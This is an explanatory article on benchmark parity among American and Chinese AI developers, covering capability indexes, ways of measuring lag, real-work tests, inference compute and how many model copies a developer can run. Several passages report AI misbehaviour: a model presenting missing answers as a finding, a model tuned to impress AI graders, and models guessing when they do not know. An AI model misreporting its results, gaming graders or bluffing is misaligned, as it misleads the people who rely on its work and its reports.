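# Benchmark parity and real-world power among AI developers

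## What benchmark parity is and why it may not mean equal power

Benchmark parity means that the best models of two AI developers score about the same on standard tests of ability. In late 2026 it roughly holds among three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, while Chinese developers trail them by two to nine months, depending on who measures. Near-equal scores have encouraged the view that no single company or country will dominate through AI. That view is justified only if a developer's power in the world comes mostly from the ability of its best model. Power may depend at least as much on how many copies of the model the developer can run and whether those copies are used in important settings.

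### Benchmarks, indexes and frontier developers

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. The tasks might be a few hundred mathematics problems, or faults in real software that the model has to repair. Each benchmark covers a narrow range of skill, and it can't distinguish the best models once they get nearly everything right, so researchers combine many benchmarks into an index.

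The most useful index for judging parity is the *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI), in which the research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one scale. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, counts more than 40. Epoch estimates the difficulty of each benchmark and the ability of each model together, so it can compare models that took different tests. The units are arbitrary. Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150, and scores every other model relative to those two. Scores also change as new results come in. Epoch has put the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.2 at 144.6 and, later, at 146.5, so it is best to compare models within one version of the data.

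A frontier developer is a company whose newest models are at or near the top of such rankings. In *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, Gul (2026) counts three in the United States, compared with a changing group of dozens of strong developers in China. The developer with the highest-scoring model is the leader, and one that matches or trails it is a follower.

### The standings in late 2026

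*The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported that in October Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 166 on the ECI, tying Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared the top spot. By November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had replaced them at the top of the index, according to *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026).

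Developers' positions change fast, but they don't take the lead equally often. In the data that Epoch AI drew on in September 2026, 13 models set a new record between September 2024 and June 2026. Ten came from OpenAI, two from Google and one from Anthropic. Google's best model was still about five points behind the leader in the same data. By August, two other large American developers, xAI and Meta, scored slightly below the best Chinese model.

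Models with equal overall scores can also have different strengths. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) puts GPT-6 Astra two points ahead of Fable 5.1 overall but three points behind it on software engineering. A newer benchmark, GDPx, covers fields its makers consider most valuable for frontier models, such as chip design and quantitative trading. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first on that benchmark but calls it bad at software engineering.

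### How 3 percent can equal nine months

Published figures for the Chinese lag are given in either percent or months, and the two leave very different impressions. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the state-owned newspaper China Daily, cites an estimate by the research firm Bloomberg Intelligence that the gap had shrunk to about 3 percent after a September release by the Chinese developer DeepSeek. ChinaTechNews.com reported the firm's June figure as 6 percent in *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). But the writer Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* (November 2026), puts the American developers' lead at six to nine months.

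The gap between the best American and Chinese models in March 2026 can fairly be described as under 3 percent or as seven to nine months. Stanford's AI Index, which China Daily also cites, put it at 2.7 percent. On the ECI, the best American model stood at 158.6 and the best Chinese one at 148.2. The record on the ECI has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024, so that 10.4-point gap amounts to almost nine months of progress. Epoch AI instead counts the time since the leading American model last scored no more than a point above the current best Chinese one, which gives a little over seven months for mid-March.

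The percentage gap looks small because its denominator includes what all serious models can already do. GPT-4, released in March 2023, scores 22 percent below Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, but few people would call those two models close. The percentage also depends on where the scale starts. In July 2026, Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, scored 157.3 against Fable 5's 162.5, a gap of 3 percent. Subtracting 100 from every ECI score would leave the ranking unchanged but increase that gap to 8 percent.

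Months are a better unit, though not a precise one. Kimi K3's gap works out at four to five months, but the error margins on the two scores are wide enough that the true gap could be close to zero or above nine months. A lag in months also grows by a day every day until the follower releases a new model. Other estimates therefore vary. Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University told China Daily two to three months, Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* cites a figure from Mozilla, and Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warns of up to nine. Epoch's average since 2023 is seven months, with a range of four to 14. Four to nine months seems the most defensible estimate for late 2026.

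A follower's score can also depend on access to the leader's technology. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) separates home-grown ability from ability that derives from the United States, for instance through smuggled chips or distillation (training a model on another model's outputs). A follower that stays close by these means might fall back if the leader cut them off, and its score would not reflect that risk.

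### Whose power, and over what

The political scientist Robert Dahl proposed in 1957 that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. Power in this sense is a relation between parties in a particular matter, whereas a benchmark score describes how a model performs alone on a test. Dahl's definition is a little narrow for AI, since a company that cures a disease or builds a better chip changes the world without necessarily making anyone obey. Real-world power here means the ability of a developer, or of its government, to bring about outcomes it wants, including when others resist.

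A model can add to the power of its users, its developer or a government, so it matters whose power is meant. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected partners access to Mythos Preview, a model that can find and combine software vulnerabilities on its own. According to Anthropic's *2028* (2026), the model helped the makers of the Firefox browser fix almost 20 times as many security bugs in one month as in an average month of 2025. Firefox's makers gained security, while Anthropic had the power to choose who got access. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese developer had built such a model first, the Chinese Communist Party would have had first use of it, which would have given the power to a government.

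Benchmark scores also don't measure the power that governments have over developers. American export controls limit the chips that Chinese developers can buy. According to Freedom Frequency's article, Beijing presses the same companies to buy domestic chips instead. A Chinese developer could reach parity on every benchmark and still be subject to both governments' pressure.

### From parity to balance

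David Sacks, then the White House's special adviser on AI, gave the best-known version of the optimistic argument in August 2025. In a post reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025), he disputed the prediction of a "rapid take-off", in which the leading model improves itself and leaves all others behind. He observed that the leading models instead had similar scores and that companies kept overtaking each other. Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) drew the political conclusion that competing models were dispersing power. The technologist Ramez Naam, in *Common AI Narratives are Wrong (Video and Part 1)*, likewise expects AI to become a commodity that nobody monopolizes.

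Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. Several developers have models of nearly equal ability.
2. If their models are nearly equal, none of these developers can overpower the rest.
3. If none can overpower the rest, power stays balanced.

Step 1 is roughly true of the three American leaders, at least for the models they have released, and less true of Chinese developers. Step 3 needs some care, because developers that cannot overpower one another might still combine, or a government might take control of several. Step 2 is the doubtful one, because it assumes that nothing besides the model differs enough between developers to matter.

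Sacks's evidence supports this claim less well than a narrower one, that no model had begun improving itself at a runaway pace by August 2025. If a leader's model had done so, followers should not have been able to catch up, but they did. That is reasonable evidence against a runaway, but it does not show whether two developers with equal models could do equal things with them. Sacks also allowed that the situation could change.

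### What decides power when scores are close

A defender of step 2 could reply that model quality determines everything else. The best model attracts customers, whose payments buy chips, which train the next model. Better models also speed up the research that produces their successors. And some tasks have capability thresholds. If a model cannot find a hidden flaw in software, running a thousand copies of it may not help. On this view, near-equal scores are good evidence of near-equal power, but a lag of several months is alarming because the leader reaches each threshold first. Anthropic comes close to this position when it describes model capability as a primary driver of adoption and distribution. The evidence is mixed. Anthropic points out that companies have been slower to adopt Chinese open-weight models (models whose parameters are public) than the best closed ones. However, China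 Daily reports that DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash was the most-used model in early October on OpenRouter, a service that gives programmers access to many models.

Lennart Heim, a researcher on AI and computing power, argued nearly the opposite in RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025). Heim compares chips to factory equipment. A manufacturer with few production lines can still make an excellent product, but not in large quantities. Even American companies spend only a fraction of their computing capacity on training their best models, so a country with much less capacity can concentrate it on one project and match the result. The shortage matters later, when the model is put to use. Heim likens AI systems to virtual employees whose number depends on the available chips. With roughly ten times China's capacity, the United States could run proportionally more of them, in drug discovery,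 logistics or AI research itself, and the gains would compound. The two countries could then have equal benchmark scores but very unequal power. This argument depends heavily on the assumption that there would be equally useful work for the additional systems to do.

Heim also forecast that China would probably match American models during 2025, but on the ECI it did not. At the end of that year the best American model, GPT-5.2 Pro, scored 155.1 and the best Chinese model, DeepSeek-V3.2, scored 146.5, a gap of about seven months. No Chinese model passed OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, until Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 did in January 2026. The wrong forecast does little to weaken Heim's main point, which assumes Chinese parity for the sake of argument. If anything, it suggests that Heim underrated the importance of chips, because a shortage may limit the quality of the best model as well as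 the number of copies.

Anthropic's May 2026 essay takes a position between these two. It describes the contest between the United States and China as having four fronts: intelligence (who has the most capable models), domestic adoption, global distribution, and resilience (political stability through the economic transition). It considers intelligence the most important but not sufficient, because China could come out ahead with slightly weaker models if it built them into its economy and security services faster and sold them cheaply abroad. Computing capacity contributes to all four fronts because developers need it to train and serve models.

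Anthropic has a commercial interest in the essay's conclusions. It sells top-ranked closed models, and it uses the essay to ask the American government to tighten chip controls and stop distillation, both of which would hurt its Chinese competitors. Its ranking of the fronts therefore deserves somewhat less weight. Anthropic's admission that better deployment could beat a better model is more credible because it works against the company's interest in selling the better model, though it also makes the call for action more urgent.

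The disagreement is easier to handle with a crude formula:

power ≈ quality of work × number of copies × access to places where work has effects

Quality means how good the results are on real tasks, which a benchmark score only approximates. Access covers customers, company systems, laboratories, government offices and armed forces. Suppose two developers have the same benchmark scores, quality and access, but one can run ten times as many copies of its model. Under the formula, that developer has ten times the power. If the other developer had ten times the access, their power would be equal again. A developer with excellent models and enormous capacity but no access would have very little power.

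The formula does not always hold. Where a task has a threshold, more copies of a model do not make up for lower quality, as defenders of model quality argue. The factors also influence one another, since good models win access and access brings in money for chips. The factors do not always belong to the same organisation either. A developer may supply the model, a cloud company the chips and a customer the access. The product of the factors then describes what the three could do together, which can be far more than the developer could do if the other two refused to cooperate.

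## What equal scores leave out about the quality of work

Two models can tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index and still produce work of different quality. In November 2026, researchers at Epoch AI gave six models tasks from Epoch's own work and graded the results by hand against the standard they expect of employees. Hong reports that GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two were roughly level at the top of the index. None of the six met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analyzing a data center.

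### How Epoch tested real work

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes the first round of these tests, from October. Six models attempted 11 tasks, including designing graphics, planning research projects and drafting short articles. Unlike most benchmarks, the tasks require a model to find its own background material. Graders used a rubric listing the requirements a human employee's work would have to meet, and the score is the share met. Only a score of 100 percent means that Epoch could safely hand the task to a model. Epoch had already dropped one task, making basic charts, because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try.

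The failures included serious errors of judgment. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and allowed them so little text that 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about the models. In the November round, Hong found that models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and preferred their own output to better human work. That last preference is especially harmful because a model that can't recognize better work will struggle to improve its own.

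GPT-6.2 Astra missed 35 percent of the requirements and Fable 5.2 missed 18 percent, so an editor would have about twice as many faults to fix in Astra's work. The two companies' previous best models had each met 65 percent of requirements in October. If the two rounds are comparable, OpenAI's new model rose on the index without improving on Epoch's tasks.

The exact size of the gap is less reliable, because with 11 tasks, one task going from complete failure to full marks moves the average by nine points. Other tests of practical work also rank the models differently. GPT-6.2 Astra ranks first on GDPx, which has 206 tasks that Kan and colleagues made with 14 specialist partners. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) reports that the best model scored only 12 percent when the benchmark came out. Because these rankings differ, "quality of work" is probably not one quantity, and a company choosing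 between two tied models would have to test them on its own tasks.

### Guessing instead of admitting ignorance

Models with similar scores also behave very differently when they don't know something. The testing firm Artificial Analysis asks models factual questions on many subjects and measures how often they guess when they can't answer correctly. The rate is 59 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55 percent for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, according to the firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). In late October, the rate was 50 percent for Claude Opus 5.5, 11 percent for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4 percent for Gemini 4 Argon, according to its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026).

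Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 of 100 questions. One guesses on 59 percent of the remaining 40 and gives about 24 wrong answers. The other guesses on 4 percent, gives one or two wrong answers and leaves the other 38 or so unanswered. Both have the same accuracy, but only the second model's answers are safe to use without checking each one.

Composite scores barely reflect this difference. Artificial Analysis gives avoiding wrong guesses 5 percent of the weight in its index. But OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra is second only to Fable 5.2 in factual accuracy, so it has fewer occasions to guess than most models. Guessing also does little harm when answers are easy to check, for example when tests can show whether a program works.

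### Training aimed at the tests

A developer knows which public benchmarks reviewers will quote, so it can write practice tasks in the same format, let the model attempt them many times and reinforce whatever scores well. The model then gets much better at tasks in that format and perhaps somewhat better at related ones. The benchmark score fully reflects the improvement in the tested format, but users benefit mainly from the improvement on related tasks. This need not involve cheating, though a cruder version occurs when the test questions themselves end up in the training data.

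Training can also teach a model to write answers that its grader, often another AI model, will rate highly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, describes GPT-6.2 Astra as very good at this when the grader is an AI. He also describes it as able to solve extremely hard problems but poor at working out what the user wanted. Human graders would presumably be harder to impress, which fits the model's weaker result at Epoch. But this is one commentator's impression, and nobody has shown that it explains the 17 points.

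Developers also choose which results to publish. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, it reported results on 35 benchmarks. The model beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 and GPT-5.6 Sol on 19. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 (2026) counted 24 tests of vision or agents (models that carry out tasks in many steps) among the 35, and none of cybersecurity, biology or serious mathematics. By scaling01's estimate, Kimi K3 was about a month and a half behind the American frontier on Artificial Analysis' index, which then gave heavy weight to agent tasks and short coding problems, but about five months behind on the ECI. Training for highly visible tests may explain part of that difference, though scaling01 also considers distillation and luck.

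### Tests that no longer separate models

Saturation, where the best models get nearly everything right, hides differences even if nobody trains for the test. A little arithmetic shows how. The statistical model behind many ability scales says that a model of ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

The odds of success, p / (1 − p), are then e^(θ − δ). Suppose a stronger model has three times a weaker one's odds on every task. On an easy test where the weaker model scores 97 percent, the stronger one scores 99. On a hard test where the weaker model scores 44 percent, the stronger one scores 70. The same difference in ability produces a gap of 2 points on the easy test and 26 on the hard one.

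Testers therefore keep replacing their tests. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists 14 retired tests or versions of tests. One is GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions that the firm dropped in September 2026 because models had saturated it. The firm also cut a set of 70 physics problems to 40 by removing the 30 that seven leading models had solved on every attempt. On the remaining 40, GPT-6 Astra leads Claude Opus 5.5 by 72 percent to 61. If both models solved the other 30, the gap on the full set would be about six points instead of 11.

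Even hard tests soon become too easy for the best models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98 percent on the hardest tier of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath and 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of turning software flaws into working attacks. Neither test can now show how much better a later model is than GPT-6 Astra.

### Scores at different inference budgets

A model can usually do better if it is allowed to think longer, check its work and try again. This takes inference compute, the computing capacity used to run a trained model. Testers usually limit it by capping the number of tokens, the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes. A benchmark score therefore measures how well a model does with a particular amount of compute.

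In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) measured how much the token budget matters. They ran six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five benchmarks and added earlier results from two cybersecurity tests. They allowed 10 to 1,000 times the usual number of tokens. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, the limit was 5 million tokens per attempt instead of about 64,000. Models could summarize their earlier work when they ran short of memory, and could submit new answers repeatedly. In one of two conditions, the researchers told them whether each answer was right.

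Scores on cybersecurity tests, FrontierMath, Humanity's Last Exam and TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks, kept rising well past the usual budgets. Gains on other tests were smaller. Newer models generally scored higher at large budgets, where they solved harder tasks more reliably. Two models that tie at a small budget could therefore score very differently at a large one. The condition with feedback somewhat overstates how well the models would do in practice, because few real tasks provide immediate feedback on each attempt.

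Commercial settings produce differences just as large. On the fifth version of the Artificial Analysis (2026) index, released in October, Claude Opus 5.5 scores 35 at low effort and 58 at maximum effort, which costs ten times as much per task. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 46, between the two. GPT-6.1 Sol scores 55 at about an eighth of what Opus 5.5 costs at maximum effort. Models with equal scores can also produce very different amounts of output. In Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Argon ties with GPT-6 Astra on an earlier version of the index but produces 62,000 tokens per task, compared with Astra's 27,000.

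McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting scores across a range of budgets and comparing models at the same budget. This would clearly help in judging power, too. What a model can do at maximum effort matters for a few very valuable problems, but most work will run at whatever budget the user can afford.

### Chinese models on private tests

If followers train for public tests, their scores should fall further behind on held-out ones, whose questions or answers the tester keeps private. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and found this pattern. By DeepSeek's own figures the model was about as good as American models released two months earlier. CAISI's tests put it about eight months behind. A selection of the scores, in percent:

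| Test | Held out? | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME 2025) | No | 100 | 92 | 90 | 97 |
| Science questions (GPQA Diamond) | No | 96 | 91 | 87 | 90 |
| Software repair (SWE-Bench Verified) | No | 81 | 79 | 73 | 74 |
| Moving programs to another language (PortBench) | Yes | 78 | 60 | 41 | 44 |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | Mostly | 79 | 63 | no result | 46 |

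On the three public tests, DeepSeek's model scores within seven points of GPT-5.5 and beats Opus 4.6 in mathematics. The gaps are larger on the two private, held-out tests, where it trails GPT-5.5 by more than 30 points and Opus 4.6 by at least 16.

Training to the test is only one possible explanation. Saturation explains the mathematics scores, but probably not the software ones, since even GPT-5.5 had room to improve on SWE-Bench Verified. GPT-5.4 mini, a small American model, has almost the same pair of software scores as DeepSeek's model. Either both developers trained for the public test to a similar degree, or PortBench requires something that weaker models generally lack. CAISI's cybersecurity test suggests the second explanation. Its challenges come from a university's training platform, so it is not one of the held-out tests, yet GPT-5.5 scored 71 percent and DeepSeek's model scored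 32 percent.

Artificial Analysis' results are similarly mixed. When the firm raised the weight of private material to 60 percent of its index, the gap between the leader and the best open-weight model grew from 3 points to 12. But it also introduced harder tests at the same time, so the wider gap can't be attributed to privacy alone. On one private test of long office projects, Kimi K3.1 Pro beat Gemini 4 Carbon.

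The practical gap looks widest in cybersecurity. In UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), models attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps, while the most capable American models averaged 28.5. The evaluators had switched off the American models' safeguards, so the comparison reflects the models' capabilities rather than what ordinary customers can get from them. The gap is less dramatic when measured in time. Mantell and Stewart put October's best open-weight model six to seven months behind the best closed ones in cybersecurity, close to Epoch's average for the overall Chinese lag.

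### How much the gaps matter

A skeptic could object that all of these measurements are too rough to outweigh near-equal scores, and many of the tests are small. A score of about 60 percent on 40 questions has a margin of error of roughly 15 points either way, although comparing models on the same questions narrows it. Kimi K3 completed the simulated network attack in 1 of 10 attempts, while two American models completed it in 6 and 7. If the models were equally capable, a difference at least as large as 1 against 6 would occur by chance about 6 percent of the time. CAISI also belongs to one of the two competing governments, though it fixed its list of tests before seeing the results and reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA Diamond.

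Scores can be too low as well as too high. Small token budgets make models look weaker than they are, and may affect the leader's models most. Epoch removes tasks that models can already do, so its average understates their usefulness. These are good reasons to distrust any exact figure for the gap in quality, including a claim of exact parity.

The more important reply is that cheaper models may be good enough. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, expects that for most everyday purposes Fable 5.2 will be no better than Opus 5.5 in any way that matters. Kan and colleagues say that Fable 5.2 is already not worth its price for many tasks. CAISI found DeepSeek V4 Pro cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, on five of seven benchmarks. If most of the economy's work is this ordinary, a follower could lose little by having a somewhat weaker model.

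That argument is strong for routine work, but less so for tasks with a threshold, where it is weak. The most severe kind of software attack lets the attacker run any program on the target's machine. On ExploitBench, the most capable American models achieved this in an average of 20 of 41 cases, and Kimi K3 in none. Kan and colleagues expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from fields that can profit from using the very best models, which would make the hardest tasks matter out of proportion to their number.

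## How inference compute determines how many copies a developer can run

The number of copies of its model a developer can run depends mainly on how much inference compute it can spare and how much each task uses.

### From chips to worker-equivalents

To produce one token, a language model does about two arithmetic operations for each active parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Active parameters are the ones the model uses for that particular token, which in many large models is a small part of the total. A developer's daily output is therefore roughly:

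tokens per day = chips × operations per second per chip × utilization × 86,400 / (2 × active parameters)

Utilization is the share of its top speed that a chip reaches in practice, and 86,400 is the number of seconds in a day. The next step is to divide by the tokens it takes to do what a person does in a working day:

worker-equivalents = tokens per day / tokens per human workday

In October 2025, Epoch AI calculated how many tokens OpenAI could generate a day with GPT-5. It estimated that OpenAI had chips equal to 1.1 million of Nvidia's H100s and used about 480,000 of those to run models. An H100 can do roughly 2 × 10^15 operations a second in the low-precision arithmetic common in inference. At 12 percent utilization, which is near the middle of Epoch's range, 480,000 of them do about 10^25 operations a day. Epoch guessed that GPT-5 has 50 to 300 billion active parameters, so each token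 takes 100 to 600 billion operations. That comes to between 10 trillion and 100 trillion tokens a day.

An estimate based on usage figures was similar. ChatGPT was probably sending about 4 billion messages a day. If each took 4,000 tokens, and use by outside programmers added another quarter, the total would be 20 trillion tokens a day. Epoch combined the two methods and got a median of 19 trillion.

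The number of tokens in a human workday is harder to estimate. People think at around 380 words a minute, or about 240,000 tokens in eight hours, which would make OpenAI's daily output equal to the work of 80 million people. But GPT-5 may need far more tokens than a person for the same work. The research group METR tests models on software tasks that it has also timed people doing, and GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to 1 million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour. At that rate, a workday would take 800,000 to 8 million tokens, and OpenAI could run 2.4 to 24 million worker-equivalents. Epoch's combined estimate has a median of 7 million, with a 90 percent interval from 400,000 to about 300 million.

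The interval is wide because the formula multiplies several poorly known quantities. Utilization could be from 5 to 30 percent, a factor of six. The guess about active parameters could vary by another factor of six, and estimates of tokens per workday range from 240,000 to 8 million, a factor of 33. If all three were wrong in the same direction, the answer would change by a factor of about 1,200. An older method, which divides a company's computing capacity by the estimated computing speed of a human brain, gives only about 100,000 workers for the same chips.

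Even the median covers only tasks the model can do. Seven million worker-equivalents of GPT-5 could not have replaced seven million employees, because most jobs include tasks GPT-5 couldn't do however many tokens it used. The newest models are less limited in this way, but they still don't meet Epoch's employee standard.

A newer estimate covers the whole world's chips rather than one company's. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) uses shipments of high-bandwidth memory, the component that limits chip production, to estimate how many chips manufacturers could make from 2025 through 2027, then multiplies by the number of agents each chip can run. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* gives the result as 33 to 171 million agents running the best models at the same time. Because agents can work nights and weekends, they would log as many hours as 140 to 700 million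 full-time employees. This comparison counts only hours, and in an hour an agent may do much more than a person or nothing useful.

### The same model on a tenth of the chips

The ratio between two developers' copies is easier to estimate than the number either can run. If both run the same model equally well, the unknown utilization, parameter count and workday cancel out, and the ratio of copies equals the ratio of chips. Suppose a leader has Epoch's figure of 480,000 H100-equivalents and a follower has a tenth as many. In the last column, the follower's model matches the leader's on benchmarks but uses three times as many tokens per task.

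| | Leader | Follower, same model | Follower, three times the tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100-equivalents for inference | 480,000 | 48,000 | 48,000 |
| Tokens per day | 19 trillion | 1.9 trillion | 1.9 trillion |
| Tokens per human workday | 2.7 million | 2.7 million | 8.1 million |
| Worker-equivalents | 7 million | 700,000 | 230,000 |

If a developer has ten times as many chips as a rival and its model needs a third as much compute per task, it can run thirty times as many copies, even when the two models' benchmark scores are equal. A threefold difference in compute per task is plausible, since Gemini 4 Argon used 2.3 times as many tokens per task as GPT-6 Astra when the two tied.

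Token counts alone can be misleading, though, because the computing needed for each token depends on the size of the model. If the follower's model had a third as many active parameters, each token would take a third of the computing and the gap would shrink back to tenfold. Better software around the model can also reduce the number of tokens it needs.

### Reading, writing and batching

The formula's "utilization" term combines many factors. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) breaks them down for one case, the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.6 running on a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips.

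A model handles a request in two stages. In the first, called prefill, it processes the whole prompt in parallel, which keeps the chips' arithmetic units busy, and caches intermediate results for reuse. In the second, called decoding, it writes its answer one token at a time. For each token, the chips must fetch the cache and all 500 gigabytes of the model's parameters from memory, but they do little arithmetic with this data, so the arithmetic units are idle much of the time.

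Batching reduces the waste. The chips can fetch the parameters once and use them to write the next token for hundreds of users. Suppose B users each send a prompt of 8,000 tokens and get 1,000 back. By Epoch's figures, the rack needs:

for arithmetic: 1.5 × B milliseconds

for moving data: 869 + 0.5 × B milliseconds

The rack can move data and do calculations at the same time by reading new prompts while it writes answers to earlier ones, so a round takes as long as the slower of the two. With 100 users, moving data is slower, at 919 milliseconds, and the rack writes about 109,000 tokens a second. With 869 users, both take 1.3 seconds and the rack writes about 667,000 tokens a second. Adding more users makes everyone wait longer without increasing the number of tokens the rack writes per second.

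Real racks run slower than predicted. After comparing its predictions with 111 test runs, Epoch AI lowered its estimate for one rack from 640,000 tokens a second to 400,000. Engineering skill also affects output. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens and the large one checks them all in one step, which raises total output by a factor of 1.6 to 2. Two developers with the same chips and model could therefore run different numbers of copies, though the difference is probably less than tenfold.

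A count of H100-equivalents can misstate how many copies a set of chips will run, because it compares only arithmetic speed and memory is often the limit. Li's *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* therefore also accounts for memory and the links between chips.

### Why agents use up so much capacity

Epoch AI also estimated what the world's GB200 and GB300 chips could produce if they ran only Kimi K2.6. At the end of 2025 there were about 3.4 million of these chips, which made up roughly 40 percent of the world's AI computing capacity. The estimate depends heavily on how much the model reads before it writes. The last column below gives the total of tokens read and written.

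| Type of request | Tokens read per 1,000 written | Tokens written per second | Tokens read and written per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| General use | 8,000 | 20 billion | 180 billion |
| Typical coding agent | 25,000 | 6 billion | 156 billion |
| Long agent session | 128,000 | 500 million | 65 billion |

Output falls by a factor of 40 between the first row and the last, mostly because the agent reads 16 times as much for every token it writes. An agent that repairs a program has to read the code, the error messages and the record of its earlier attempts before it changes a line. The rest of the drop, a factor of just under three, occurs because each token takes more compute in a long context, since the model has to relate it to everything before it.

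The bottom row is probably too pessimistic for real agents. Epoch AI treated each request as a single exchange, but an agent working on one task sends nearly the same context repeatedly, and the chips can reuse the cached results. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) reports that long-context agent work now dominates commercial inference, and that more than 95 percent of the context in its dataset of coding sessions came from the cache. Reuse saves most of the arithmetic of prefill, but the cache still takes up scarce memory.

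Raw token traffic is a bad measure of work done because it includes text that agents have already read. Downing (2026), in *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode*, reports that agents used 7.3 trillion tokens on OpenRouter and humans 1.4 trillion. Most of the agents' tokens were text they had already read. A developer that reports five times its rival's traffic might be doing five times the work, or its agents might be rereading more text.

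### Shortage or glut

A tenfold advantage in copies matters most when computing capacity is scarce. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the world's capacity to serve a model of a given size grows about 3.4-fold a year, while demand seems to grow about tenfold. The demand growth figure comes from Google's token traffic and an outside estimate for all providers combined. If every software engineer who uses AI daily used it as heavily as staff at Apple or Meta do, demand would be between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens a second, by Epoch's estimate. The high end would already exceed what the chips could supply for long agent sessions. If supply starts at six times demand, these growth rates would use up the surplus in about 20 months.

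That forecast is shaky. Token totals combine large and small models, and much of the growth may come from small ones. Supply may also be growing faster. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that capacity for agent work rose by that factor, while arithmetic capacity rose only by a factor of 2.6. If capacity grew 4.6-fold a year, the same surplus would last about 28 months. According to Epoch AI, the price of any fixed level of ability is also falling by a factor of 13 a year, so a shortage would mainly affect the largest models. Developers with few chips would then have to raise prices, limit use or move customers to smaller models. Anthropic has already reduced quotas at peak hours.

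There could also be a glut of chips. Li and Bye calculate that if companies used 20 percent of the new chips to serve paying customers at current prices, they would take in $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year. At recent growth rates, the leading developers' revenue would reach only about $1 trillion a year by the end of 2027. If the demand doesn't appear, the owner of ten times as many chips might have trouble finding profitable work for them. Heim's argument that a country with more chips gains power in proportion would then hold only for uses that don't need customers, such as AI research.

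### Buying a higher score with more inference

Developers partly choose how many tokens a model uses per task, since longer thinking raises scores. In Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, worked out how this reduces the number of copies they can run. Training happens once, and afterwards the developer can use the same chips to run the model. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has estimated that those chips could run millions of copies. Extra inference, however, uses more compute on every task. If a model needs 100 times as much inference per task to reach some level of ability, the same chips can run only 1 percent as many copies.

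Ord suggests a rule of thumb for comparing the two ways of improving a model, with both measured in powers of ten:

effective scale-up = scale-up of pre-training + 0.7 × scale-up of inference

Pre-training is the main phase of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Under this rule, matching a tenfold increase in pre-training compute takes about 27 times as much inference compute, since 10^(1/0.7) ≈ 27. The tenfold increase in pre-training also makes each copy take more compute to run, because the model is usually about three times as large. The same improvement therefore divides the number of copies a developer can run by about three if it comes from pre-training, and by about 27 if it comes from inference.

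Developers with the same benchmark scores can differ greatly in how many copies they can run. Suppose a follower trained its model with a tenth of the leader's compute and matches the leader's scores by having the model think longer. The smaller model uses about a third as much compute per token but needs 27 times as many tokens, so each task takes 8.5 times as much compute. If the follower also has a tenth of the leader's chips, it can run one copy for every 85 of the leader's. These numbers are illustrative, but a benchmark result at maximum effort doesn't reveal such a gap unless the tester also publishes how much compute each task used.

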